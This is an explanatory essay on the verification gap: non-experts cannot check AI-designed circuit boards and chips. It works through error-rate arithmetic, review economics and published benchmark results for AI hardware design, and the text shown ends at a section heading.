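# The verification gap in AI-generated engineering work: unnoticed errors when the user cannot check the design

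## What is the verification gap, and what has to be checked in a hardware design?

The verification gap is the difference between what an AI system can produce for a person and what that person can check. It now matters in practice in electronics, because AI systems design circuits for people who never learned to design one. Suppose a gardener with no training in electronics wants a small battery-powered board that measures temperature and humidity in a greenhouse and sends the readings to a phone. The gardener describes it to an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools such as design software), answers a few questions, and gets back a folder of files that a circuit-board factory will accept. The gardener only has to pay to have the board made, but cannot tell from the folder whether it will work.

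Requests like this are realistic as of late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that the company's model Claude designed, all of which worked without any fixes to their circuitry. The models Anthropic had tried a little over a year earlier could not reliably lay out a board. According to Posch's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026), OpenAI makes the narrower claim that its GPT-6 Astra can turn a finished circuit diagram into a complete board layout in the design program KiCad.

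Private users have had successes too. In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, Svensson (2026) describes asking for a synthesizer module and getting one that worked. The model designed it in about thirty minutes, and the project cost roughly $200. But Svensson had designed a few boards before, and measured the parts when they arrived in case the documentation had left something out. The gardener probably would not have known to take these measurements, which led to a small revision before the boards went to the factory.

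The delegator is the person who gives the AI a task and decides whether to use the result. The delegator's position depends on whether the design is right and, separately, on whether the delegator can tell.

| | The delegator can tell | The delegator cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The design is right | Orders it with good reason | Orders it on trust, and it works |
| The design is wrong | Sends it back | Orders it on trust, and it fails |

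The verification gap is the right-hand column, whose two cells look the same to the delegator on the day of the order. A better AI moves designs from the bottom row to the top, but it does not by itself move a delegator from the right column to the left. The bottom right-hand cell produces escaped errors, which are faults still in the work when someone accepts, manufactures or uses it.

The same person can be able to spot one fault in a design but not another. Frazelle (2026), in *Home Hardware, Part 1*, describes designing a home sensor board with OpenAI's Codex agent and noticing, in a rendered picture, that the USB and Ethernet sockets faced into the board. Anyone who has plugged in a cable could have seen that. An AI review agent found that the design also grounded an antenna pad that should have had no electrical connection, a fault few owners would find by looking.

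Other writers use "verification gap" differently. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports that Sonar, a software-testing firm, applies it to programmers who distrust AI-written code but do not always check it. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* summarises a related idea from economists, that AI makes work cheap to produce while the human capacity to check it stays scarce. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* uses the chip industry's phrase "verification productivity gap" for a problem of professional teams. Here the term refers to one person, such as the gardener, who delegates one piece of work and cannot check it, whereas Sonar's programmers could mostly check the code if they chose to.

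A figure such as "ninety percent correct" is an illustration rather than a measured constant, since the true rate depends on the model, the board and what counts as a fault. People also use it for two different quantities. It may mean an error rate of ten percent, where ten designs in a hundred contain a fault that matters before review, or a detection rate of ninety percent, where a review catches ninety of every hundred faulty designs. If ten designs in a hundred are faulty and nobody reviews them, a hundred orders produce ten bad boards. With a review that catches nine in ten faulty designs, they produce one.

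### Why a person may be unable to check

The most obvious obstacle is the user's lack of expertise. Vittoria Lanza, who works on an automatic circuit checker called Ohmatic, listed some typical AI faults for Make, a publisher for hobbyist builders. One was a 100-microfarad capacitor in a package about a millimetre long, which is too small for that value. Another was a relay with no diode across its coil, so the transistor driving it fails the first time the relay switches off. Lanza has a product to promote, and a list of examples doesn't show how common such faults are, but it does show why they are hard to see. A missing diode leaves no blank space in the drawing, and only someone who already knows that a relay needs one will look for it.

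An engineer who knows all of this may still lack the time to check a design. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI review tool from the company AllSpice, explains what a manual review involves. A moderately complex board may have hundreds of components spread over dozens of pages of diagram. Each component has a datasheet, which can run past 100 pages, where the manufacturer states its pins, limits and recommended circuits. The reviewer has to compare every connection with the relevant datasheet.

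The form of the AI's output can make checking even slower. In Frazelle's *Home Hardware, Part 2* (2026), a reviewer opened the agent's circuit diagram and objected that it was not a diagram. The agent had arranged the components in a grid and connected them with named labels instead of drawn lines. KiCad could process it, but a person could not see which parts belonged together. The agent then redrew it with the parts grouped by function and compared the connections before and after to make sure the circuit had not changed.

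Sometimes knowledge and time are not enough, because a design property can't be tested before manufacture. Frazelle wanted better Bluetooth range and a board that would survive in a wall box at 60°C, plus whatever heat it generated itself. Calculations could make both plausible, but nobody could measure either until the boards existed. A delegator who lacks knowledge or time can pay for an expert or for more of an expert's hours, but when no test is available, the only remedy is to build something and try it.

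### The stages of a board

*Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Pearce, 2026) covers the use of generative AI across the whole life cycle of a printed circuit board (PCB), the plate that carries the components and the copper tracks between them. The stages range from specification and parts supply to assembly and distribution, and a fault can enter at nearly any of them.

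Work begins with the requirements. The gardener's board has to run for a certain number of months on one battery, reach the house by radio and withstand damp. If the gardener never mentions damp, the AI may design a good sensor for indoor use. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, checking that a design meets its specification, from validation, checking that the specification is what the user needs. Svensson's synthesizer passed verification but only partly passed validation. It played as intended, but its knobs sat so close together that Svensson called the ergonomics terrible. That would be a serious defect in most instruments, but only the owner could judge that it was tolerable in a module he rarely adjusts. People who delegate a design know things about their needs that no hired engineer does, but it is hard for them to know which ones to mention.

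The choice of components also has to be checked. Every part has limits on voltage, current and temperature, and exceeding them does not always produce an obvious failure. Dumont and colleagues give the example of a 3.3-volt signal driving an input made for 1.8 volts, which can damage the component or make it malfunction silently. An electrically suitable part may also be out of stock, and its substitute may have a different footprint (the pattern of copper pads it sits on).

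The schematic then shows which components the circuit uses and how their pins connect. Typical faults here are two swapped pins or a supply line that runs to the wrong place. Design programs run an electrical rule check (ERC) on the schematic, which can confirm that a chip's reset pin is connected but not that the connection matches the datasheet. First-time designers often work directly from the manufacturer's example. *Designing and assembling my first PCB* (2026) describes how a software developer built a small temperature and humidity board, much like the gardener's, by copying the connection diagram from the sensor's datasheet into KiCad. That developer was also a beginner, but knew where the connections had come from, whereas a delegator who receives a finished schematic does not.

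Layout determines where each component in the schematic sits and where the copper runs. Frazelle's backward sockets were a layout fault that remained after the agent had reviewed the pin assignments, the routing and the clearances. Other layout faults can be found only by calculation. A track that feeds an antenna needs a particular characteristic impedance (the ratio of voltage to current in a signal travelling along it), which for Frazelle's board was 50 ohms. The track width that gives this impedance depends on the distance between the track and the layer of grounded copper beneath it. With 0.1164 mm of insulation in between, the factory's calculator gave a width of 0.1778 mm; with 0.2064 mm, it gave 0.3203 mm. Frazelle and a friend who was checking the design argued at length because they had used different distances, and the AI had used the right one.

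The width is therefore correct for only one construction of the board, which the customer has to order at the fabrication stage. If the customer selects the wrong option, even a correct design file produces a faulty board. Any fault already in the design is also repeated in every copy, and Svensson's factory had a minimum order of five.

Many faults appear when the board is first powered on, a stage engineers call bring-up. The builder measures the supply voltages, loads the software and checks whether the board responds. Svensson blew a resistor in an early test because the multimeter was on the wrong setting, but recognised the mistake and repaired the damage. A novice like the gardener, with the same dead board, could suspect the design, the soldering or the measurement, but would have no way to tell which was at fault. Lanza similarly complains that the person holding an AI-designed circuit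 board cannot tell whose mistake it was.

### The stages of a chip

Chip design follows similar steps, with code replacing most of the drawings. Engineers write a specification and then describe the chip's behaviour in register-transfer level (RTL) code, from which software generates the circuits. They simulate the design with a testbench, a program that feeds it inputs and checks its outputs. For small and critical parts, they may add formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that the design has a stated property for all the inputs covered. A factory then makes the chip.

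The specification is a weak point because people write it in ordinary language. Janapa Reddi and Tschand, in *The Trust Problem*, point out that when AI-written RTL behaves unexpectedly, the error may be in the code, the specification, or the reader's interpretation of the specification. Simulation is limited by the number of states a design can have. They put a simple 32-bit processor at about 2^10,000 possible states, of which a billion tests a second for the age of the universe would cover about 2^88. The standard example of an error that testing missed is Intel's Pentium processor of 1994, which divided certain pairs of numbers incorrectly. Replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. The Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities were failures of specification. The affected processors worked exactly as their designers intended, but the designers had overlooked a security risk.

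A chip can fail as a whole even if all its parts are correct. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail when hardware, software and power supply interact under real conditions, although each block works, the tests are complete and the proofs pass.

Professional teams often have this problem too. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents on chip projects had first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production, down from 14.4% in 2024. According to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the survey had 604 participants, 320 of them on chip projects, and verification took roughly half of project time. Siemens sells verification tools, and makers of processors and AI accelerators were strongly represented,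 so 5% is probably too low for simpler chips. Still, these respondents are specialists with large budgets for checking. The trained engineer in the left-hand column of the table is better placed than the gardener but can still miss errors.

### Why a late fault costs more

A wrong connection in a schematic takes a few minutes to correct. Once the layout exists, correcting it may mean moving components and rerouting tracks. After fabrication, it means a respin, a new manufacturing run to replace the faulty one. Each stage builds on the one before, so a late correction undoes more work, and the error usually takes longer to find.

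Dumont and colleagues put a board respin at tens of thousands of dollars and weeks to months of delay. Their figure applies to companies with products to launch, and it comes from a firm that sells a way to avoid respins. Svensson's whole project cost about $200, and the boards arrived in about a week. Respinning a chip costs far more because the factory needs a new mask set, the stencils that carry the design. An older estimate, in SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, puts a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for 90- to 45-nanometre chips, rising to around $40 million at 3 nanometres.

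Software developers rarely face anything like this, since they can usually send out a correction after release. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes firms that brought into chip design the habit of shipping early and patching later, and underestimated how much verification they would need. Software can still improve or change some finished hardware. Updates reduced the danger from Meltdown and Spectre, and Svensson can change the synthesizer's sounds by editing its code, but no update can turn a socket around or add a missing diode.

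At hobby prices, ordering a board without checking the design can work if any fault is harmless and easy to recognise. Developments Today's *From code generation to device building* recounts how Samuel Beek followed ChatGPT's wiring advice for an electric door opener and blew every fuse in the house. Even if the failure is harmless, a respin won't help the gardener until somebody has found the fault, because a second order from the same files brings five more boards with the same fault.

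## What does "ninety percent correct" mean to someone who cannot find the other ten percent?

For a delegator who can check designs, a ten percent error rate means the extra work of looking through ten designs to find and fix the bad one. The gardener, who cannot check any of them, takes a ten percent risk of a bad design with every order. A review by someone else reduces that risk by an amount that depends on the error rate, e, the detection rate, d, and the false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of sound designs that the review wrongly rejects.

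A fraction e(1 − d) of all designs are faulty and get through the review, and a fraction (1 − e)(1 − f) are sound and get through. The delegator accepts both groups without being able to tell them apart, so the share of accepted work that is faulty is:

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose an AI produces a hundred designs, ten of them faulty, and the reviewer never rejects a sound one (f = 0).

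| Detection rate | Faulty designs accepted | Sound designs accepted | Faulty share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no review) | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 50% | 5 | 90 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1 | 90 | 1.1% |

False alarms make the result worse because they remove sound designs from the accepted pile. A reviewer who catches half the faulty designs but also rejects 30% of the sound ones leaves 5 faulty and 63 sound, so 7.4% of the accepted work is faulty. A reviewer who rejects half of all designs at random also has a 50% detection rate, but 10% of the designs the gardener accepts are still faulty. A review helps only if it rejects faulty designs at a higher rate than sound ones, so judging it requires both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

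The formula covers only accepted designs, and the gardener still needs a board when the review rejects one. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who can hand a task to an AI, in which a caught error becomes a success only if the worker then does the task correctly without the AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the worker catches 90% of its errors and redoes the work correctly 75% of the time. The job then succeeds in 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.75, or about 97%, of cases. The gardener cannot design a circuit, so the 0.75 becomes zero. The review still prevents nine out of ten bad orders, but the gardener's chance of getting a working board from the first design remains 90%.

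The gardener can ask the AI for another design when the review rejects one, but the new design may repeat the old fault. If the faults in each new design were unrelated to those in the last, the gardener could keep asking until one passed, and 1.1% of accepted designs would be faulty, as before. Predictable Designs' *6 Hardware Decisions You Should NEVER Trust AI to Make* describes a case in which the fault was repeated. A first-time product builder asked an AI for a latch, a small circuit that holds a signal on or off until something changes it. The circuit didn't work, and days of adjusting component values didn't help. The AI's reworked version came with pin tables and check marks but contained the same wrong circuit. One of the consultancy's engineers simulated it, saw it fail just as it had on the bench, and worked out that the product needed a different type of latch.

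### Ninety percent of what?

So far "ninety percent" has meant that ninety designs in a hundred have no fault that matters. People also use such figures for the parts of a design, which is a very different measure. Dumont and colleagues note that a moderately complex board may have thousands of pins. If an AI connects 99.9% of pins correctly, a board with a thousand pins has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of being entirely right. To raise that chance to 90%, the AI would have to get no more than roughly one pin in 9,500 wrong.

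The score may also count a task as solved if the AI succeeded in at least one of several attempts. Evaluators call this measure pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes it from pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If each of five independent attempts has a 90% chance of success, at least one succeeds 99.999% of the time, while all five succeed 59% of the time.

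The gap is large in practice too. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 467 tasks that involved calls to simulated web services, five times each. The models scored between 85% and 92% when a task counted as solved if any attempt passed, and between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to pass. A delegator who can test five designs and keep one that works gets the higher success rate, but the gardener can't tell which design works and so gets the success rate of a single attempt, however many designs the AI produces.

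### How small error rates compound

The pin calculation applies to any series of decisions. If a design needs n decisions, each right with probability p, and one wrong decision spoils the result, the chance that the whole design is right is p^n. With ten decisions at 90% each, the whole design is right 35% of the time. With fifty at 99%, it is right 61% of the time, and with sixty-nine, less than half the time. The gardener's board involves choices of sensor, radio, voltage regulator, battery, connectors, antenna and many small supporting parts, so fifty decisions is a reasonable estimate.

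This assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong decision doesn't change the chance that the next is wrong, and that nobody corrects anything along the way. Wan and colleagues could test the prediction because they had models attempt subtasks both singly and in chains of twenty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a 35% pass rate on the long chains, but it passed 72.7%. Across all the models, on the chains without suspect tasks, the predicted pass rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked the end of a chain and the earlier steps it depended on, but didn't count some other mistakes. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlated ability, meaning that a model that does well early in a chain tends to do well later too.

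Errors are also more likely to follow other errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, an agent's step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after an incorrect one. In tasks that involved operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. In circuit design, an agent that picks the wrong supply voltage early on could then choose a regulator, battery and resistors to suit it.

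For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more designs with no faults. If the risk at each step depends only on whether the previous step was right, the software figures give a long-run error rate of about 4.8% per step. At that rate, 9% of fifty-step jobs would have no mistakes if errors were independent, compared with about 21% if they were clustered. The remaining jobs contain more mistakes each, so a reviewer is less likely to find them all. If a design has three faults and a reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting each one, the reviewer will find at least one 97% of the time but all three only 34% of the time. A gardener who asks the AI to fix the faults the reviewer listed, and then orders the board, will usually still get a bad one.

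An agent that noticed and repaired its own errors could do better than p^n suggests. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

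Researchers have also tried to link the length of a job to its success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. This is p^n with minutes in place of decisions. In February 2026 he withdrew the idea and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk per minute falls as the task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the data cannot establish this. The risk would appear to fall even if it were constant within every task, as long as some tasks were harder than others, because the successes at long durations would mostly be easier tasks. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests a rising risk for five leading models, under assumptions that can't be verified from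 the data.

The dispute matters to someone who delegates work and needs high reliability. An AI that succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person ten hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes if its risk of failure were constant. If the risk declined at the typical rate Ord reports, the limit would be about half a minute. Ord adds that another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% limit twenty times longer than Hamilton's curve does. He calls the true figure "deeply uncertain".

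### The average task and the task at hand

A reliability figure normally averages over many tasks, while the gardener has only one. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent completes one task 20% of the time and another 80% of the time. If the first makes up three quarters of the work, the average success rate is 35%, which is not the actual rate for either task.

An average of ninety percent can hide the same kind of split. Suppose four requests in five are for simple boards, which the AI gets right 98% of the time, and the fifth is for a board with a radio, which it gets right 58% of the time. The overall success rate is 90%, but the gardener wants a radio, so the relevant error rate is 42%. If a review catches half of all faulty designs, 5.3% of accepted designs would be faulty at the average error rate, compared with 27% for radio boards. Even if the review catches nine in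 ten, almost 7% of accepted radio boards would be faulty.

Evidence from software suggests that AI success rates differ widely between tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run many models on 228 software tasks, often several times each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when a model repeated a task, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been only about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with success rates predicted from task length. So a system with a 90% average may nearly always succeed on most kinds of task and nearly always fail on the rest. Someone with a task of the second kind would gain little by trying again.

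Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that averages can also overstate how well an AI handles the tasks people bring to it. He compares an AI's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with spans that alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person at a random point on the bridge is on a long span 80% of the time, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. Someone who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's 5-metre average. Doubling the number of pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer ones.

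The bridge is a thought experiment, and the effect depends on how testers choose their tasks. A test set of well-documented textbook circuits would probably overstate an AI's ability, while one of notoriously difficult boards would understate it. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts at the same tasks cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. Where results exist for the gardener's type of circuit, they are a better guide than any overall score.

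### A system that marked its doubtful tenth

Gans then considers a walker who can see the pylons. This walker crosses the short spans and avoids the long ones, and so gets some use out of a bridge that nobody should cross blindly.

The equivalent in circuit design would be an AI that marked the designs it was unsure of. Suppose two systems each produce ten faulty designs in a hundred, but only the second marks any as doubtful, and the ten it marks are the faulty ones. Its customers can safely order the ninety unmarked designs and take the other ten to an engineer, while the first system's customers have to pay for a hundred reviews or risk ordering a faulty design.

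In practice, the AI would mark some sound designs and miss some faulty ones. If seven of the ten marked designs are faulty and three are sound, three faulty designs remain among the ninety unmarked ones, an error rate of 3.3%. The escaped-error formula gives the same result if the AI is treated as its own reviewer, with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 3.3%.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer, given the harm from a mistake and the harm from declining. Later researchers described a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, its error rate on those cases. In the example, the AI keeps 90% coverage and cuts its risk from 10% to 3.3%. This works only if the AI is more likely to mark an answer as doubtful when it is wrong. Predictable Designs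 complains that AI sounds exactly as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and marks from such a system would not help a delegator find the errors. How well this describes current models is a separate, empirical question.

### What one review is worth

Suppose a respin costs $30,000, within the range Dumont and colleagues give for companies. With a 10% chance of a fault, the expected loss on an unreviewed design is $3,000. An engineer offers to review it for $1,500 and catches 70% of faulty designs. The review removes $2,100 of the expected loss and costs $1,500, so it saves $600 on average.

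That margin is narrow. The review pays for itself only if the error rate exceeds the review's price divided by the loss it can prevent, or 1,500 / (0.7 × 30,000), which is about 7%. At an error rate of 5%, the review costs $450 more than it saves. False alarms also reduce the saving. At an error rate of 10%, if the engineer raises a groundless objection to one sound design in five and each objection costs $2,000 to settle, the average bill rises by $360 and the saving falls to $240.

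The same prices show what marks would be worth to a company that orders a hundred such designs.

| Arrangement | Cost of reviews | Faulty designs that escape | Cost of respins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 10 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Review of all 100 | $150,000 | 3 | $90,000 | $240,000 |
| Review of 10 chosen at random | $15,000 | 9.3 | $279,000 | $294,000 |
| Review of the 10 the AI marked, 7 of them faulty | $15,000 | 5.1 | $153,000 | $168,000 |
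| Review of the 10 the AI marked, all faulty | $15,000 | 3 | $90,000 | $105,000 |

Even the imperfect marks save the company more than reviewing every design would. Reviewing ten designs at random is nearly worthless, because on average only one is faulty.

An expected loss of $3,000 is a more useful guide for a company placing a hundred orders than for a person placing one, who has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing $30,000. A small firm that could not survive a $30,000 loss has good reason to buy the review even if it costs more than it saves on average. The calculation also counts only the cost of the respin. A missed sales season or a battery fire can cost much more, and a fault that appears only after delivery may mean replacing the product in every customer's home.

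The answer is different at hobby prices. If the gardener's boards cost $200, a 10% chance of failure is an expected loss of $20, and a $1,500 review would not be worth it even if the design were certain to be faulty. The gardener should order the boards and see whether they work. Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more generally. In their model, checking takes effort, and the chance of finding an error depends on both that effort and the person's ability to check. Effort brings no benefit to someone with no such ability, so it is rational for them not to check, even without laziness or misplaced trust. They also find that choices change abruptly with ability, so a slightly better checker may verify carefully while a slightly worse one, facing the same AI and the same costs, doesn't check at all.

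Predictable Designs, which has an interest in recommending engineers, suggests using AI where mistakes cost little and experts where they cost a lot. It recommends AI for tasks such as writing first drafts of code and summarizing a 300-page datasheet so the reader can decide which parts to read closely. One of its examples of an expensive mistake is switching from a pre-certified radio module to a bare chip to save a couple of dollars. The whole product then needs radio testing, which can cost more than the first production run.

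Unchecked work is a reasonable bet when a failure does little harm, the delegator can undo it, and a test shows it quickly. A temperature display that stays blank on the first evening meets all of these conditions. A low price alone is not enough, since a charger that slowly overheats its battery can be dangerous even if it cost only $20. The latch builder's circuit was cheap and failed at once, but the builder still lost days because the test showed that the circuit was wrong without showing why.

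### How little a clean record proves

If a system gets 10% of its board designs wrong, about 53% of its users will still see their first six boards all work. A delegator who can't check the designs may judge from that record that the next board will probably work too.

Clinical trial statistics can measure how much a clean record proves. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives an upper limit on the rate of harm from a treatment that has harmed none of n independent patients. If the true rate is π, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper limit is the π that makes this chance 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For all but small n, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

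| Designs in a row without a failure | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |

Thirty successes are thus compatible with this section's initial ten percent error rate, and hardly any private user will ever order thirty different boards. Three successes, the number of working prototypes in Anthropic's account, would not on their own rule out an error rate of fifty percent. Companies can also choose which demonstrations to publish, and the rule does not correct for that selection.

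The trials have to be independent, and this condition is easy to break. Wan and colleagues had a group of tasks that none of their 19 models solved in five attempts each. If all 95 attempts were independent, the failures would put the chance of success below about 3%. But repeated attempts by one model tend to end the same way, so they counted each model once, which raised the limit to 14.6%. Many of the models also came from the same developers, and counting roughly seven independent lines of development raised the limit to 34.8%. By the same reasoning, thirty versions of one sensor board, all built around the same regulator and radio module, are closer to one trial than to thirty. They also provide little evidence about the first board with a motor on it, or about the model that replaces the current one next month.

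All of this assumes that the delegator recognizes a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who are told that a drug caused no serious harm to ask first how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The gardener's sensor might read two degrees too high, or drain its battery in four months instead of the year a correct design would last. Without a second thermometer or an expected battery life to compare with, the gardener would count both boards as successes.

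The rule of three can take this into account. If the delegator recognises only a share r of failures, a clean record of n boards puts an upper limit of about 3/(n × r) on the error rate. Someone who would notice one failure in five, and has seen none in thirty boards, can exclude only error rates above about 50%. To lower the limit to 10%, that person would need 150 boards without a visible fault, whereas an engineer who tested each board properly would need thirty. If the delegator would recognise no failures, r is zero and no number of boards sets a limit.

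## How often do AI-generated hardware designs fail?

Success rates in published tests of AI-designed hardware range from under 5% to over 90%, mostly because the tasks and the criteria for success differ. AI systems get most small circuit diagrams right and about half of the larger ones. In May 2026 they got almost no complete boards right. Newer models are much better at layout, but it is less clear how often their complete boards work. None of these figures directly measures the gardener's chance of receiving a working sensor, though some are better estimates of it than others.

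### Complete boards

The benchmark closest to the gardener's order is *EDA Bench*, which was submitted anonymously to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026. In each of its 35 tasks, an AI agent has to rebuild a public open-hardware design. The easiest are small adapters, such as one that brings the contacts of a USB-C socket out to pins, and the hardest are large carrier boards for compact computers. The agent receives a written prompt and a computer with KiCad installed, and has to produce a complete project with a routed board. It isn't given the original design, although in the main runs it could search the web for it.

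A program then grades the board by finding its external connectors, following the copper from pad to pad, and simulating what happens when signals arrive at the connectors. The agent may use a different circuit from the original as long as the board behaves correctly at its connectors. Partly correct behaviour earns part of a point, but a serious fault, such as a short circuit, swapped connector pins or missing circuitry, caps the score.

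The authors also tested the grader. All 35 of the original human-designed boards scored 1.0. After the authors deliberately broke each board, usually by removing its working circuitry, none scored above 0.15. Deleting the copper tracks from the USB-C board reduced its score to zero, while renaming its connectors made no difference.

The grader can therefore distinguish a good board from a ruined one, but it is less certain that it would pass a good board by a different designer. Its requirements describe the original boards, so those were always likely to pass, and the paper reports no score for an engineer working from the same prompts as the agents. Some AI boards may have lost points because the agent had to guess which connector arrangement would pass.

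The results below come from saved designs that the authors regraded on May 6, 2026.

| Model and reasoning setting | Readable projects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | 31 of 35 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 35 of 35 | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 11 of 35 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 21 of 35 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 1 of 35 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 0 of 35 | 0% |

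A project is readable if the grader can open and evaluate it. At the medium setting, GPT-5.5 produced a readable project every time but scored only 2.8%. A gardener who opened one of these projects in KiCad and saw a board would have learned almost nothing about whether it worked. The typical faults in the readable boards were also hard for a novice to see. Many had plausibly labeled connectors whose pads were connected to nothing or whose pins were attached to the wrong signals. In others, a connection that should have been continuous was split between separate pieces of copper.

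The best score, 4.6%, counts the hardest tasks five times as much as the easiest and includes much partial credit, so it is not the share of boards that worked. Without the weighting, the best configuration earned 1.75 of 35 possible points. The scores by difficulty imply that it earned less than one point in total at each difficulty level, so none of its boards can have received the full marks that the human originals did. Nor was 95% of each board necessarily faulty, since one swapped pair of pins can cap the score of an otherwise sound design.

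Simple boards did no better than complicated ones. The same figures imply an average of about 1.4% on the seven easiest tasks, compared with 13.75% on the four of medium difficulty. With so few boards, the difference may be due to chance, but it gives the gardener no reason to think a simple request is safe.

In six further sets of runs with OpenAI models, the authors switched off web access, and the agents produced no readable projects. The authors take this as a sign that their setup relied on finding public sources as well as on operating KiCad. If so, the scores may overstate how well an agent would do on a new board, which has no published original to find. But an agent that can't produce a readable file probably has a problem with its tools or instructions, so these failures are weak evidence of how much electronics the models know.

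All of these runs date from the spring of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate how well the models the gardener would use now can perform.

### Circuit diagrams

Success rates are far higher when the AI only has to produce the schematic. *PCBSchemaGen*, a poster by Zou, Han and colleagues for a US Department of Energy review in July 2026, reports that Google's Gemini-3-Flash produced a correct schematic in 77.5% of single attempts. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 63.6%. The 65 tasks range from sensor circuits with a handful of pins to systems with more than 150.

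| Type of circuit | Tasks | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Power stages | 9 | 91.8% |
| Digital circuits and microcontrollers | 13 | 90.3% |
| Power supplies | 6 | 81.1% |
| Analog sensing | 11 | 80.0% |
| Data acquisition | 7 | 80.0% |
| Power converters | 7 | 73.3% |
| System integration | 8 | 51.7% |
| Battery management and motor control | 4 | 46.7% |

The overall figure combines very different scores. The lowest score comes from only four tasks, so one of them could change it by up to 25 percentage points. But the larger systems also scored badly on eight tasks, and the pattern holds when the tasks are sorted by difficulty. The model passed 86.3% of attempts at easy tasks and 61.0% at hard ones.

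The gardener's sensor needs a sensing circuit, a power supply and a microcontroller with a radio, which fall under separate rows of the table. If the AI's chances on the three were independent, it would get all of them right in about 59% of attempts (0.80 × 0.811 × 0.903). That is close to the 51.7% the model scored on system integration, where it also had to make the parts work together. This model's chance of getting the gardener's schematic right was therefore probably closer to 50% than to the 77.5% average.

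The model had a good deal of help. It wrote the circuit as code, which other software turned into a KiCad schematic. A checking program found errors and returned them to the model to fix. The researchers had also prepared short descriptions of the 44 chips in the benchmark, which cut the information about a chip from roughly 16,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) to about 300. For a chip without such a description, a user would have to rely on the AI to read the datasheet.

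The meaning of "correct" depends on the checking program. According to *PCBSchemaGen Benchmarks*, the published collection of tasks, the program compares a schematic's pins and connections with rules for the actual chips. It doesn't use a reference design for each task or simulate the circuit, so it may pass schematics an engineer would reject.

Zou and colleagues tested this with a blind review. A research scientist with more than ten years of experience in board design judged over 500 samples, and the researchers compared those judgements with the program's. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the share of samples on which two judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

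κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The review gave a κ of 0.913, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the program and the expert each passed 77.5% of the samples, they would agree on about 65% by chance, and a κ of 0.913 would mean that they actually agreed on about 97%. The expert would then have rejected only about one in fifty of the schematics that the program passed.

That is good evidence that the program judges schematics much as an experienced designer would, though it comes from a single reviewer. But the program and the reviewer both judged designs that had not yet been built, so a design with a fault that both missed would count as a success. The team did build one design, a 5-kilowatt power supply for a battery storage system, and it worked.

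### What an EEBench score means

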